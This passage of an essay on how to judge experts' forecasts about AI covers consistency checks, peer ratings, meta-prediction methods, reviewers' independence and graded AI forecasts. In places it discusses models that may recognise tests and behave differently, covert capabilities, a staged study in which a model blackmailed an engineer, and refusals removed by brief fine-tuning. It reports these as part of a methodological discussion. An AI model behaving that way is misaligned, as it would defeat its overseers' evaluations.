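Priya's averages for the four cases are 15, 25, 55 and 75, and her overall average is 42.5. The top of her fraction is 2 × 2,275/3 = 1,517. Each of her ratings is 5 points from its case's average, so the bottom is 8 × 25/4 = 50, and her index is about 30. Oskar's averages are 50, 40, 50 and 60, and each of his ratings is 10 points from its case's average, so his index is 133/200, or about 0.7. Someone who answered at random would typically score around 1 and would exceed 6.6 only about 5% of the time, so Oskar's ratings look no better than random answers. The index is rough with only four cases, so a real test should have many more.

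People can appear consistent because they remember their earlier answers. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009) asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk of flying in different weather. The qualified pilots distinguished most between the scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent, and the three groups' scores on the index, which combines both measures, did not differ significantly. In a second study, they added a task to make relying on memory harder, and more experienced pilots then tended to score higher. But only qualified pilots took part, so it remains unclear whether the improved test would have separated them from the geography students. Surveys of AI safety experts should at least leave weeks between rounds and change the order of the cases.

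### Consistently wrong, or just careless

Suppose a third panelist's ratings are each 100 minus Priya's, so he gives 90 and 80 where she gave 10 and 20. His index is the same as hers, although he considers the recipe chatbot the most dangerous of the four. Larrick and Feiler make the same point with an astrologer who reasons consistently, and perhaps eloquently, about the stars but whose predictions are unrelated to what happens.

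Mistaken beliefs about AI, such as the two in the section on self-ratings, can also lead people to give probabilities that add up perfectly and never change but are too low or too high. Passing the checks is therefore only weak evidence that someone's probability of catastrophe is accurate. Failing them doesn't always mean the probability is far off, either. If the best estimate for each of two nested events is about 10%, someone who says 9% for the broader event and 11% for the narrower one is incoherent but much closer than someone who says 60% for both.

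Carelessness can also look like incompetence. ESPAI respondents received $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes, so some may have typed numbers without much thought. Das (2001), in *Inconsistency in Response when Questions are Repeated*, proposes finding haphazard or insincere respondents by repeating a question with a different number of options. For example, a panelist might rate her concern about AI agents on a scale of 1 to 5, and later on one of 1 to 10. This takes no skill with probabilities, so if she answers 5 out of 5 and then 2 out of 10, she probably wasn't paying attention.

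When an expert's answers contradict each other, organisers can give her more time and ask the conflicting questions again. If the contradictions disappear, she was probably careless or had misread something, and the commissioner should use only the new answers. If they remain, she may know a great deal about AI but be poor at expressing it in probabilities. In that case she can explain how the systems work, and someone else should turn her explanation into numbers.

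## What other experts can reveal

A panelist who gives consistent answers may still be wrong in a way a colleague would notice. The simplest way to use colleagues' judgment is to ask them whom they respect. Commissioners do something similar when they choose panelists by title, experience or reputation.

### Reputation and accuracy

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the most respected experts give the most accurate answers. The researchers held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 experts in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. The experts briefly described their training and experience, then privately rated themselves and all the others from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions about the workshop's subject. They then answered five to ten such questions, drawn from unpublished results, regulators'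 databases and similar sources. After seeing and discussing one another's answers, they answered again.

The experts' ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.85, and the two agreed closely even in workshops where most people were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. Colleagues' ratings also rose with years of experience in all six workshops. A commissioner therefore shouldn't count a panelist's high opinion of herself and her colleagues' high opinion of her as separate evidence, because both may be based on her CV.

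The ratings were much less closely related to accuracy. Across the workshops, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, with positive numbers meaning that higher-rated experts were more accurate. None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant, but with only 13 to 25 people in each workshop, a correlation had to be at least 0.4 to reach significance. Nine of the twelve were positive, and their average, weighted by workshop size, was about 0.18 in both rounds. By the formula in the section on self-ratings, this means that the higher-rated of two randomly chosen experts would be more accurate about 56% of the time. Reputation may therefore reveal a little about accuracy, but Burgman and colleagues are right that it is a poor way to find the best experts. Colson and Cooke's review of six panels, mentioned earlier, is consistent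 with this.

Credentials may be more useful for identifying people who know too little. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) tested 76 people on questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their titles, ages, employers and past work as advisers made no clear difference to their performance. But the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report seemed better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't.

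In all six of Burgman and colleagues' workshops, the experts' answers became more accurate on average after discussion. The average of the group's final answers was usually about as good as the best-regarded person's answers, or better. Kruger and Dunning's weakest students, however, did not judge their own rank any more accurately after reading better answers than their own. Both results can be true, because a panelist can correct one estimate after hearing a good reason and still not realise how weak her other estimates are.

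### The surprisingly popular answer

Colleagues can be more useful if organisers ask them to predict one another's answers instead of rating one another. Someone who knows a fact that most others have missed can often predict their mistake, but the others don't expect her to disagree. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, and his colleagues Sebastian Seung and John McCoy turned this into a rule. Organisers ask everyone to give an answer and predict how many others will give the same one. They then choose the answer that is more common than the group predicted, which Prelec and his colleagues call the surprisingly popular answer.

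For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to think so too. People who know it's Harrisburg also expect many others to say Philadelphia. So more people reject Philadelphia than the group predicted.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about making poisons, then lets anyone download it. Organisers ask 20 panelists whether someone could remove the refusals with an hour of further training. In this example the right answer is yes, but most of them say no.

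| Answer | Panelists | Share of the panel they expect to say yes |
|---|---|---|
| No | 12 | 17.5% |
| Yes | 8 | 30% |

On average, the panelists predict that (12 × 17.5% + 8 × 30%)/20 = 22.5% of the panel will say yes. In fact 40% do, so "yes" is surprisingly popular even though it loses the vote.

To see why this works, suppose everyone on the panel agrees that 40% of them will say yes if an hour is enough, because some of them have seen it done, and that 10% will say yes by mistake if it isn't. Nobody is certain whether an hour is enough, so everyone predicts that between 10% and 40% will say yes. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that an hour is enough predicts 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5%. If an hour is enough, the actual share is 40%, which is higher than the predictions, so "yes" is the surprisingly popular answer. If it isn't, the actual share is 10%, which is lower than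 the predictions, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. The rule gives the right answer in both cases, although most of the panel says no in both.

The informed minority can also be less worried than the majority. If newspapers report that a model blackmailed an engineer, most panelists may believe it happened in ordinary use. A few may have read the original study and know that researchers invented the engineer and the situation. They would also know that most of their colleagues hadn't read it.

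Prelec, Seung and McCoy tried the rule on US state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions. It made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. In all of these subjects, at least some respondents could have known the answer.

### Bayesian truth serum

The surprisingly popular rule picks an answer for the whole group. Prelec had already published a related method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum, which gives each person a score. In its simplest form it is

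score = ln(actual share / predicted share) + Σ actual share × ln(own prediction / actual share).

The first part concerns only the answer the panelist gave. It is positive if that answer was more common than the panel predicted, where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The second part is a sum over all possible answers and penalises inaccurate meta-predictions. It is zero if the panelist predicted the shares exactly and negative otherwise.

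In the example, the geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 21.7%, so everyone who said yes gets ln(0.40/0.217) = 0.61 for the first part.

| Answer | First part | Second part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.61 | −0.02 | 0.59 |
| No | −0.25 | −0.14 | −0.39 |

Prelec designed the scores to encourage honesty on questions whose answers nobody can check. A person's own opinion is some evidence of what other people think, so she has reason to expect that it is more common than people who disagree with her believe. She therefore expects to score best by giving her real opinion, provided that the panel is large, its members start from the same assumptions, and everyone else answers honestly.

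A high score may also indicate knowledge. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd when past performance is unknown* (2020), Marcellin Martinie, Tom Wilkening and Piers Howe gave more weight to people whose own forecasts were far from what they expected others to say. On 500 yes-or-no questions, the weighted forecasts beat those from the other methods they tried, which suggests that the weight tended to go to better-informed people. But the method would also give more weight to a crank who knows that most people disagree with him, so organisers should test the weighting on seed questions before using it elsewhere.

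### Scoring teams against each other

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can resolve for decades. Organisers randomly divide forecasters with excellent records into two teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's estimates. If one team's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 2%, the organisers can score the other team's prediction against that figure the next day.

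Karger and colleagues score each team of forecasters on how well it predicts the other team's answers, and they want forecasters to get their best score by working out what is true. If a careful team knows that the other team is also careful and has the same information, its best estimate is a good guide to what the other team will say. But both teams could also score perfectly by always saying 1%, if each expected the other to do so. Organisers therefore need ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive.

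Karger and colleagues call accuracy in predicting events the gold standard and accuracy in predicting other people's judgments the silver standard. They suggest asking for both kinds of prediction whenever a question will take years to resolve. They report that a 2021 study by Karger and others found the two kinds of accuracy to be highly correlated, at least in the short run. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that people who predict other forecasters well can also predict what will happen in 2050. Karger and colleagues advise treating silver-standard scores warily, and trusting them only where they reduce noise or bias or help to predict real events.

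Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for reporting a consensus that they reject. A panelist who privately puts the risk at 30% but knows that the other team is full of sceptics will do best by predicting 1%. Likewise, a sceptic matched with a worried team has an incentive to predict a higher number than she believes. The commissioner should therefore always ask for each panelist's own estimate as well, and she can learn from comparing the two numbers.

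| Panelist | Own estimate | Predicted median |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30% | 25% |
| Samir | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Elena | 30% | 4% |

Ruth and Samir each wrongly think that most of the panel roughly agrees with them. Neither seems to know what the other panelists think, though their own estimates could still be right. Elena gives the same estimate as Ruth but knows that it is unusual, so she has probably heard the arguments against it. The commissioner can ask all three why other panelists disagree with them, and should expect a better answer from Elena.

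### When a whole field is wrong

Meta-predictions can reveal a mistake only if someone on the panel hasn't made it. If nobody knows that an hour of training removes the refusals, nearly everyone will say it doesn't and predict that nearly everyone else will agree. The votes will then match the predictions, so the organisers will see nothing unusual. When Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the people they surveyed had not expected it. If those people had also predicted one another's answers, they would probably have been accurate, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded them for sharing the mistake.

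A mistaken minority can also look like an informed one. Suppose 10% of a group believes a false theory and expects 20% of the group to believe it, while the other 90% expects only 3% to believe it. The average prediction is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3% = 4.7%, but the actual share is 10%, so the false theory is surprisingly popular. The rule fails here because the majority, unlike the people in the earlier example, doesn't know how many people would believe the theory if it were true or if it were false.

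This could easily happen in AI safety. People who are sure that AI will kill everyone within two years may talk mostly to one another, and so may people who are sure that the whole field is a fraud. Others may underestimate how many such people there are. A surprisingly popular answer is therefore a reason to ask the people who gave it for their evidence. If they cite an experiment that the majority hasn't read about, the organisers can check it, but the commissioner learns very little from the result if they offer only their conviction that everyone else is wrong.

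Recruiting panelists from different backgrounds makes them less likely to share a mistake, as long as they answer before talking to one another. But people from different fields may still have read the same few papers. If panelists list the main sources behind their estimates, the organisers can see how many estimates depend on the same evidence.

### An outsider corrects a survey

Specialists in forecasting can also overlook mistakes in their own subject. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger works, published a report on its recurring survey of AI forecasts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For one question, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each as the best match for what had happened. Their average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute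 reported this predicted share of panelists as the average expert's probability of rapid progress.

Those claims differ because the first is about a share of votes and the second is about a probability. Suppose two experts both expect 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid.

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if progress isn't rapid | Expected share choosing "rapid" |
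|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 20% | 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23% |
| Second | 25% | 4% | 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23% |

The first expert thinks that rapid progress is very unlikely but that the panel will exaggerate its likelihood. The second thinks it is five times as likely as the first does, and trusts the panel more. Both should answer 23%, so nobody can tell from that answer how likely either expert thinks rapid progress is.

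An outside reader noticed the problem. A blogger called titotal then worked through the arithmetic and raised the issue with the institute, which corrected the wording of its report but could not correct the answers. At least one panelist, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question as asking for a plain probability, and others may have done the same, so the average probably mixes answers to two different questions.

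The institute had good reason to ask about votes, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which description fits best, but the institute can count the panelists' choices and score the forecasts. As titotal suggested, it could have asked for each expert's own probability first and then for the expected vote. Karger replied for the institute that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, so the mistake had no large effect on the results. The blogger agreed that a problem with one question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest of the report.

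Neither reader needed to know more about AI or forecasting than the institute's researchers. They compared a sentence in the report with the question in its appendix, without already knowing what the researchers had meant to ask. They could do this because the institute had published the question's exact wording. A commissioner can easily repeat this check by giving someone outside the project only the questions and the final summary, and asking whether each statement in the summary follows from the answers. She should still judge each objection on its merits, since outsiders also raise many that are wrong.

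### Right answers for weak reasons

Outside reviewers can also agree with an expert's conclusion but find the argument for it poor. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. For METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

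Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which are abilities to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. METR's reviewers relied mostly on the models' limited abilities, so they accepted Anthropic's conclusion without accepting all of its supporting claims.

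The claim about unknown misalignment shows how such an argument can look stronger than it is. Anthropic bases it on four weaker claims, which draw on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of evidence would look reassuring for 30% of misaligned models. All four would look reassuring for only 0.8% of such models (0.3⁴) if they were independent, but for as many as 30% if they all depended on the same assumption, such as that models behave the same way when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

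A method that can't detect high risk will usually give a low risk estimate, even when the risk is high. Suppose a commissioner initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and compares two methods that both clear 95% of safe models.

| Method | Dangerous models it wrongly clears | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 8.6% |
| Sensitive | 10% | 1.2% |

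The weak method gives the right answer for most models because most of them are safe, but its approval lowers the probability that a model is unsafe only from 10% to 8.6% (0.1 × 0.8/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 8.6%).

An expert's reasons matter most when the commissioner applies her conclusion to the next model. If this year's models are safe because they aren't capable enough to be dangerous, that reason will disappear as models improve. An expert who believes they are safe because of their training will see no need to change her mind, and may use the same tests to approve a much more capable model. Because her first judgment was correct, scoring it won't reveal the error in her reasoning, which could lead to a serious mistake about a later model.

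The same is true of experts who rate the risk high. A reviewer might call a model dangerous because it misbehaved in a staged test that nearly every model fails. The model may be dangerous for some other reason, but she would call a safe one dangerous too. Organisers can ask any panelist, worried or not, what result would have led her to the opposite conclusion, and how likely that result would be if the opposite conclusion were true. If she can't describe such a result, her evidence probably had little effect on her answer.

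Organisers can also ask reviewers about each step of an argument, since reviewers may accept the conclusion but disagree with a step. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

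### How independent is the reviewer?

Reviewers may share the blind spots of the people they review. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where having lived with or dated the people you audit would usually count as a conflict of interest.

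Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted METR's review of the misalignment argument, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much more access for its later work on automated research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Because of these redactions, outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning the way two readers checked LEAP's.

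METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's argument in public is some evidence against Gyges' view, but it doesn't rule out shared blind spots, because people can frankly criticise friends whose assumptions they share. There is also no agreed standard that a third party could easily use to judge them both. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the companies' tests.

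A commissioner can reduce the problem by hiring two reviewers who don't work closely with each other or with the panel, one who tends to worry about AI and one who doesn't. Each should write down which steps of the argument are weak before learning what the other thinks. If both object to the same step, bias towards one camp is an unlikely explanation. If only one objects, the commissioner can ask the other to answer that objection. Both should have access to the evidence behind the argument and should list anything important that they weren't allowed to see or publish.

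## How AI forecasts have turned out

Reviewers can find weak steps in an expert's argument, but they have to wait for events to learn whether her forecasts were right. Many forecasts about AI have come due since 2025, including some from LEAP, the survey whose misreported question was discussed in the previous section. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's design.

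The LEAP panel has 339 experts: computer scientists who study AI, economists, people in the AI industry and people who work on AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, so the organisers can compare knowledge of AI with general forecasting skill. They launched LEAP in June 2025 and plan to send out a survey every month for at least three years, repeating earlier questions from the second year on. They write the rules for resolving each question in advance and pay participants according to a proper scoring rule. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 16 minutes for the ESPAI.

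### Most forecasts were too slow

AI has already reached or approached several levels that the panel expected much later.

| What people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
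| Length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time | By the end of 2026, experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast comes from Murphy and colleagues, and the result from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute published the programming figures in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and the task-length figures in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. When the task-length survey opened on 20 April, AI's longest task length was 1.5 hours. By the time the survey closed three weeks later, AI had passed the public's end-of-year forecast and nearly reached the experts'.

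The programming result is less precise than it looks because the benchmark had only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. The model that scored 33% had solved five of them, and the experts' 14% amounts to about two. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%, which would be eight.

The largest miss was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences answered another ESPAI. Todd reports that they gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. LEAP's experts had also expected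 a longer wait. Their median forecast was a 60% chance by 2040, even though their question also counted AI that only gave substantial help.

That miss is weaker evidence against an individual researcher than the 28-year gap suggests. If a researcher thought AI had the same chance of solving such a problem every year, a median of 2054 would imply a chance of about 4% by September 2026 (1 − 0.5^(1.75/29.5)), and events with a 4% chance do happen. The date may also depend on the wording, because the 2023 dates did and AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the surveys in the series as very similar.

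Even a professional forecaster appears to have underestimated how fast AI would improve at forecasting. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. By July 2026, AI models had probably matched the best human forecasters on one test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

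Forecasts about the wider economy did better. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or total output by now, and there have been none. Forecasts of harm mostly can't be checked yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050. LEAP's record so far therefore covers what AI can do and how much people use it, not how dangerous it is.

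### Who came closest

Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. He estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

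His ranking of experts above superforecasters rests on small differences. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress and their median forecast for task length was a little more accurate. They also found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Someone commissioning forecasts would have gained little by choosing one of these groups over the others, and would still have been surprised by AI.

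Todd's favorable view of company leaders also depends on how he grades them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions whose deadlines have passed and counts four as misses, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site grades each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true six months late counts as a miss, whereas Todd would say the forecast was slightly early. The site also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. A leader who always promises rapid progress, perhaps to attract investors, will look well informed whenever progress is rapid.

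One group of outsiders predicted AI progress in 2025 quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest newsletter around the start of that year.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
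| Cybench score (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld score (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did worse on whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, which gives these forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill, and a fourth, on persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category.

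Most of these forecasters were fairly junior and worried about AI. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines that could outperform people at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030, and they predicted 2025 about as well as the other half did. The date by which a panelist expects such machines is therefore a poor sign of how well she predicts the coming year.

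### Some forecasts were too fast

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in July 2026 they revised this to about 75%.

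For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It had OpenAI valued at $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. But OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario.

The 65% depends on several choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories of prediction, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this a worse measure. They also found an error in a graph they had published in 2025. Progress on the length of coding tasks was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as their model actually implied. They had an interest in rating their own predictions well, so choosing the lower average and disclosing the error count in their favour.

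Progress slower than the scenario described also doesn't prove that its authors were overconfident. According to Todd, the scenario showed the path they thought most likely, not the middle of the range they considered possible. A single story contains no probabilities, so it can't be calibrated.

Other predictions were further off. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes a prediction that AI would score 75% on a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2%. Another person predicted that an AI incident that year would cause billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, a forecast graded "likely false" in the collection.

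### Recognizing an error

All of these people made mistakes, but making a mistake is different from unrecognized incompetence. Someone who recognizes an error grades the forecast against what happened, explains why it was wrong and corrects the other forecasts that relied on the same reasoning.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that AI agents would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The best model at the time could manage tasks of about five hours. This length had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for a possible speed-up and predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours.

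Cotra acknowledged before December that her forecast was too low. Ten months at the old rate would take AI from 12-hour tasks to about 35-hour tasks, and progress no longer seemed to be following that rate. Her new estimate was over 100 hours, which requires a doubling roughly every 3.3 months. She also explained that the evidence was uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the new model. Her new forecast will be harder to score than the old one, because she expects METR, where she works, to struggle to create tasks long enough to test it. She had already shown skill as a forecaster by coming third out of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

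In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He traces his errors to two habits. When he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as similar to one from 10% to 12%, although it is more like one from 10% to 20%, since the score doubles. He says his forecasts have been more accurate since he corrected both habits. LEAP keeps his answers, so others can check this claim.

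A forecaster can change his mind without having been wrong before. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters says they are now close, but he thinks he was probably right in 2025. He had suspected they were the wrong tool for forecasting because they didn't seem good at producing new insights. He says this is clearly no longer true, since they can now solve important open problems in mathematics.

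The AI Futures Project made a larger revision in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Every author now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

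The project's update explains and corrects an earlier forecast, but nobody can check the new one yet. A critic could say that the forecasters judged their scenario too fast in February and have since drifted back towards its dates. The forecasters could reply that they published that unfavourable assessment first and then named the evidence that changed their minds. If 2027 passes without such an AI, the commissioner can see whether they assess this forecast as openly as the last one.

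Forecasters who don't revise their predictions are harder for outsiders to judge. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted AI's progress in mathematics, and Todd recalls that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but Marcus's phrase contains no probability, and one wrong remark doesn't show that someone can't recognize his mistakes. To find out, the commissioner has to read what Marcus wrote after AI solved the problems.

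A sceptic in that position might say that solving famous problems was never a sign of real ability. Whether that is a real objection or an excuse depends on whether he said it before the results came in. Epoch AI points out that some people expect human-level AI to take decades because they think benchmarks measure little that matters, not because they expect low scores. Anyone who wrote this down beforehand has nothing to correct. The same test applies to a worried forecaster who predicted hundreds of deaths in 2025 and now says that companies hid the danger. She should have said in advance how she would tell a hidden danger from a small one.

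Sarma and colleagues suggest that LEAP may show which experts update appropriately, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Its spring 2026 survey repeated a question about how much AI will change society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the average rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most people (74%) changed their answers by no more than a point, while 15% raised them by more and 11% lowered them by more, but it is not yet known who moved in the right direction.

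A person's revisions can reveal poor calibration before then. If a forecaster expects to raise her estimate next month, she should raise it now, so a well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to guess which way she will move next. Someone who has to revise upwards every few months is adjusting too little each time. The "(again)" in Cotra's title is a sign of this, and LEAP's experts may have the same problem. After the survey of late 2025, the institute reported that the experts seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. In another survey a few months later, their forecasts of task length again looked low, even before the survey closed.

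### When one surprise decides forty questions

When a panelist gets forty AI forecasts wrong, one or two underlying mistakes may explain them all. Epoch AI observes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld rise together with scores on coding benchmarks, perhaps because they all reflect the same general capability. If progress is faster than expected, most of these scores can exceed their forecasts at once.

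Suppose Ingrid thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress will be fast next year. She forecasts 40 events, each with a 90% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it isn't. Her probability for each event is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%.

Progress turns out to be fast, and 36 of the 40 events happen. If the events were independent and each had a 34% chance, the probability of 36 or more happening would be less than one in a trillion, so a commissioner who assumed independence would conclude that Ingrid is badly miscalibrated. But Ingrid gave fast progress a 30% chance, and she would have expected about 36 of the events to happen in that case.

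Statisticians often express this as an effective number of questions. If n questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are about as informative about a forecaster's average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions.

| Average correlation | What 40 questions are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 (Ingrid's questions) | 1.6 |

Luck can make people look competent in the same way. Someone who was sure that progress would be fast would have got about 36 of the 40 right, and that one correct guess about the pace might have made them look like an expert on mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. If progress had been slow that year, someone sure that AI had stalled would have looked like an expert for the same reason.

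The underestimates of 2025 and 2026 are probably not just bad luck, since experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI's benchmark scores in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk. But they are much weaker evidence than the number of missed questions suggests, because the questions tend to depend on the pace of AI progress in the same way. Organisers can learn more from each question by including some that don't. In the AI Digest survey, for example, people underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern.

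Organisers can also ask conditional questions. In LEAP's June survey on risk, respondents answered many of the questions for particular scenarios of AI progress. A panel could forecast how many serious AI incidents regulators will report if the best FrontierMath score passes a certain level, and how many if it doesn't. The organisers would score only the forecast whose condition came true. A panelist who misjudged the pace of AI progress could then still show that she understands its consequences.

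### An error that everyone shares

Organisers can instead score panelists against one another by subtracting the panel's average error on each question. This removes the effect of any surprise that hit everyone equally, and the remaining differences show who did better. The method is a sensible way to choose between panelists, but it can't show whether any of them is good enough. Todd expected more progress on FrontierMath than most of the LEAP panel did, so he would rank well on that question even though his forecast was at least 62 points too low.

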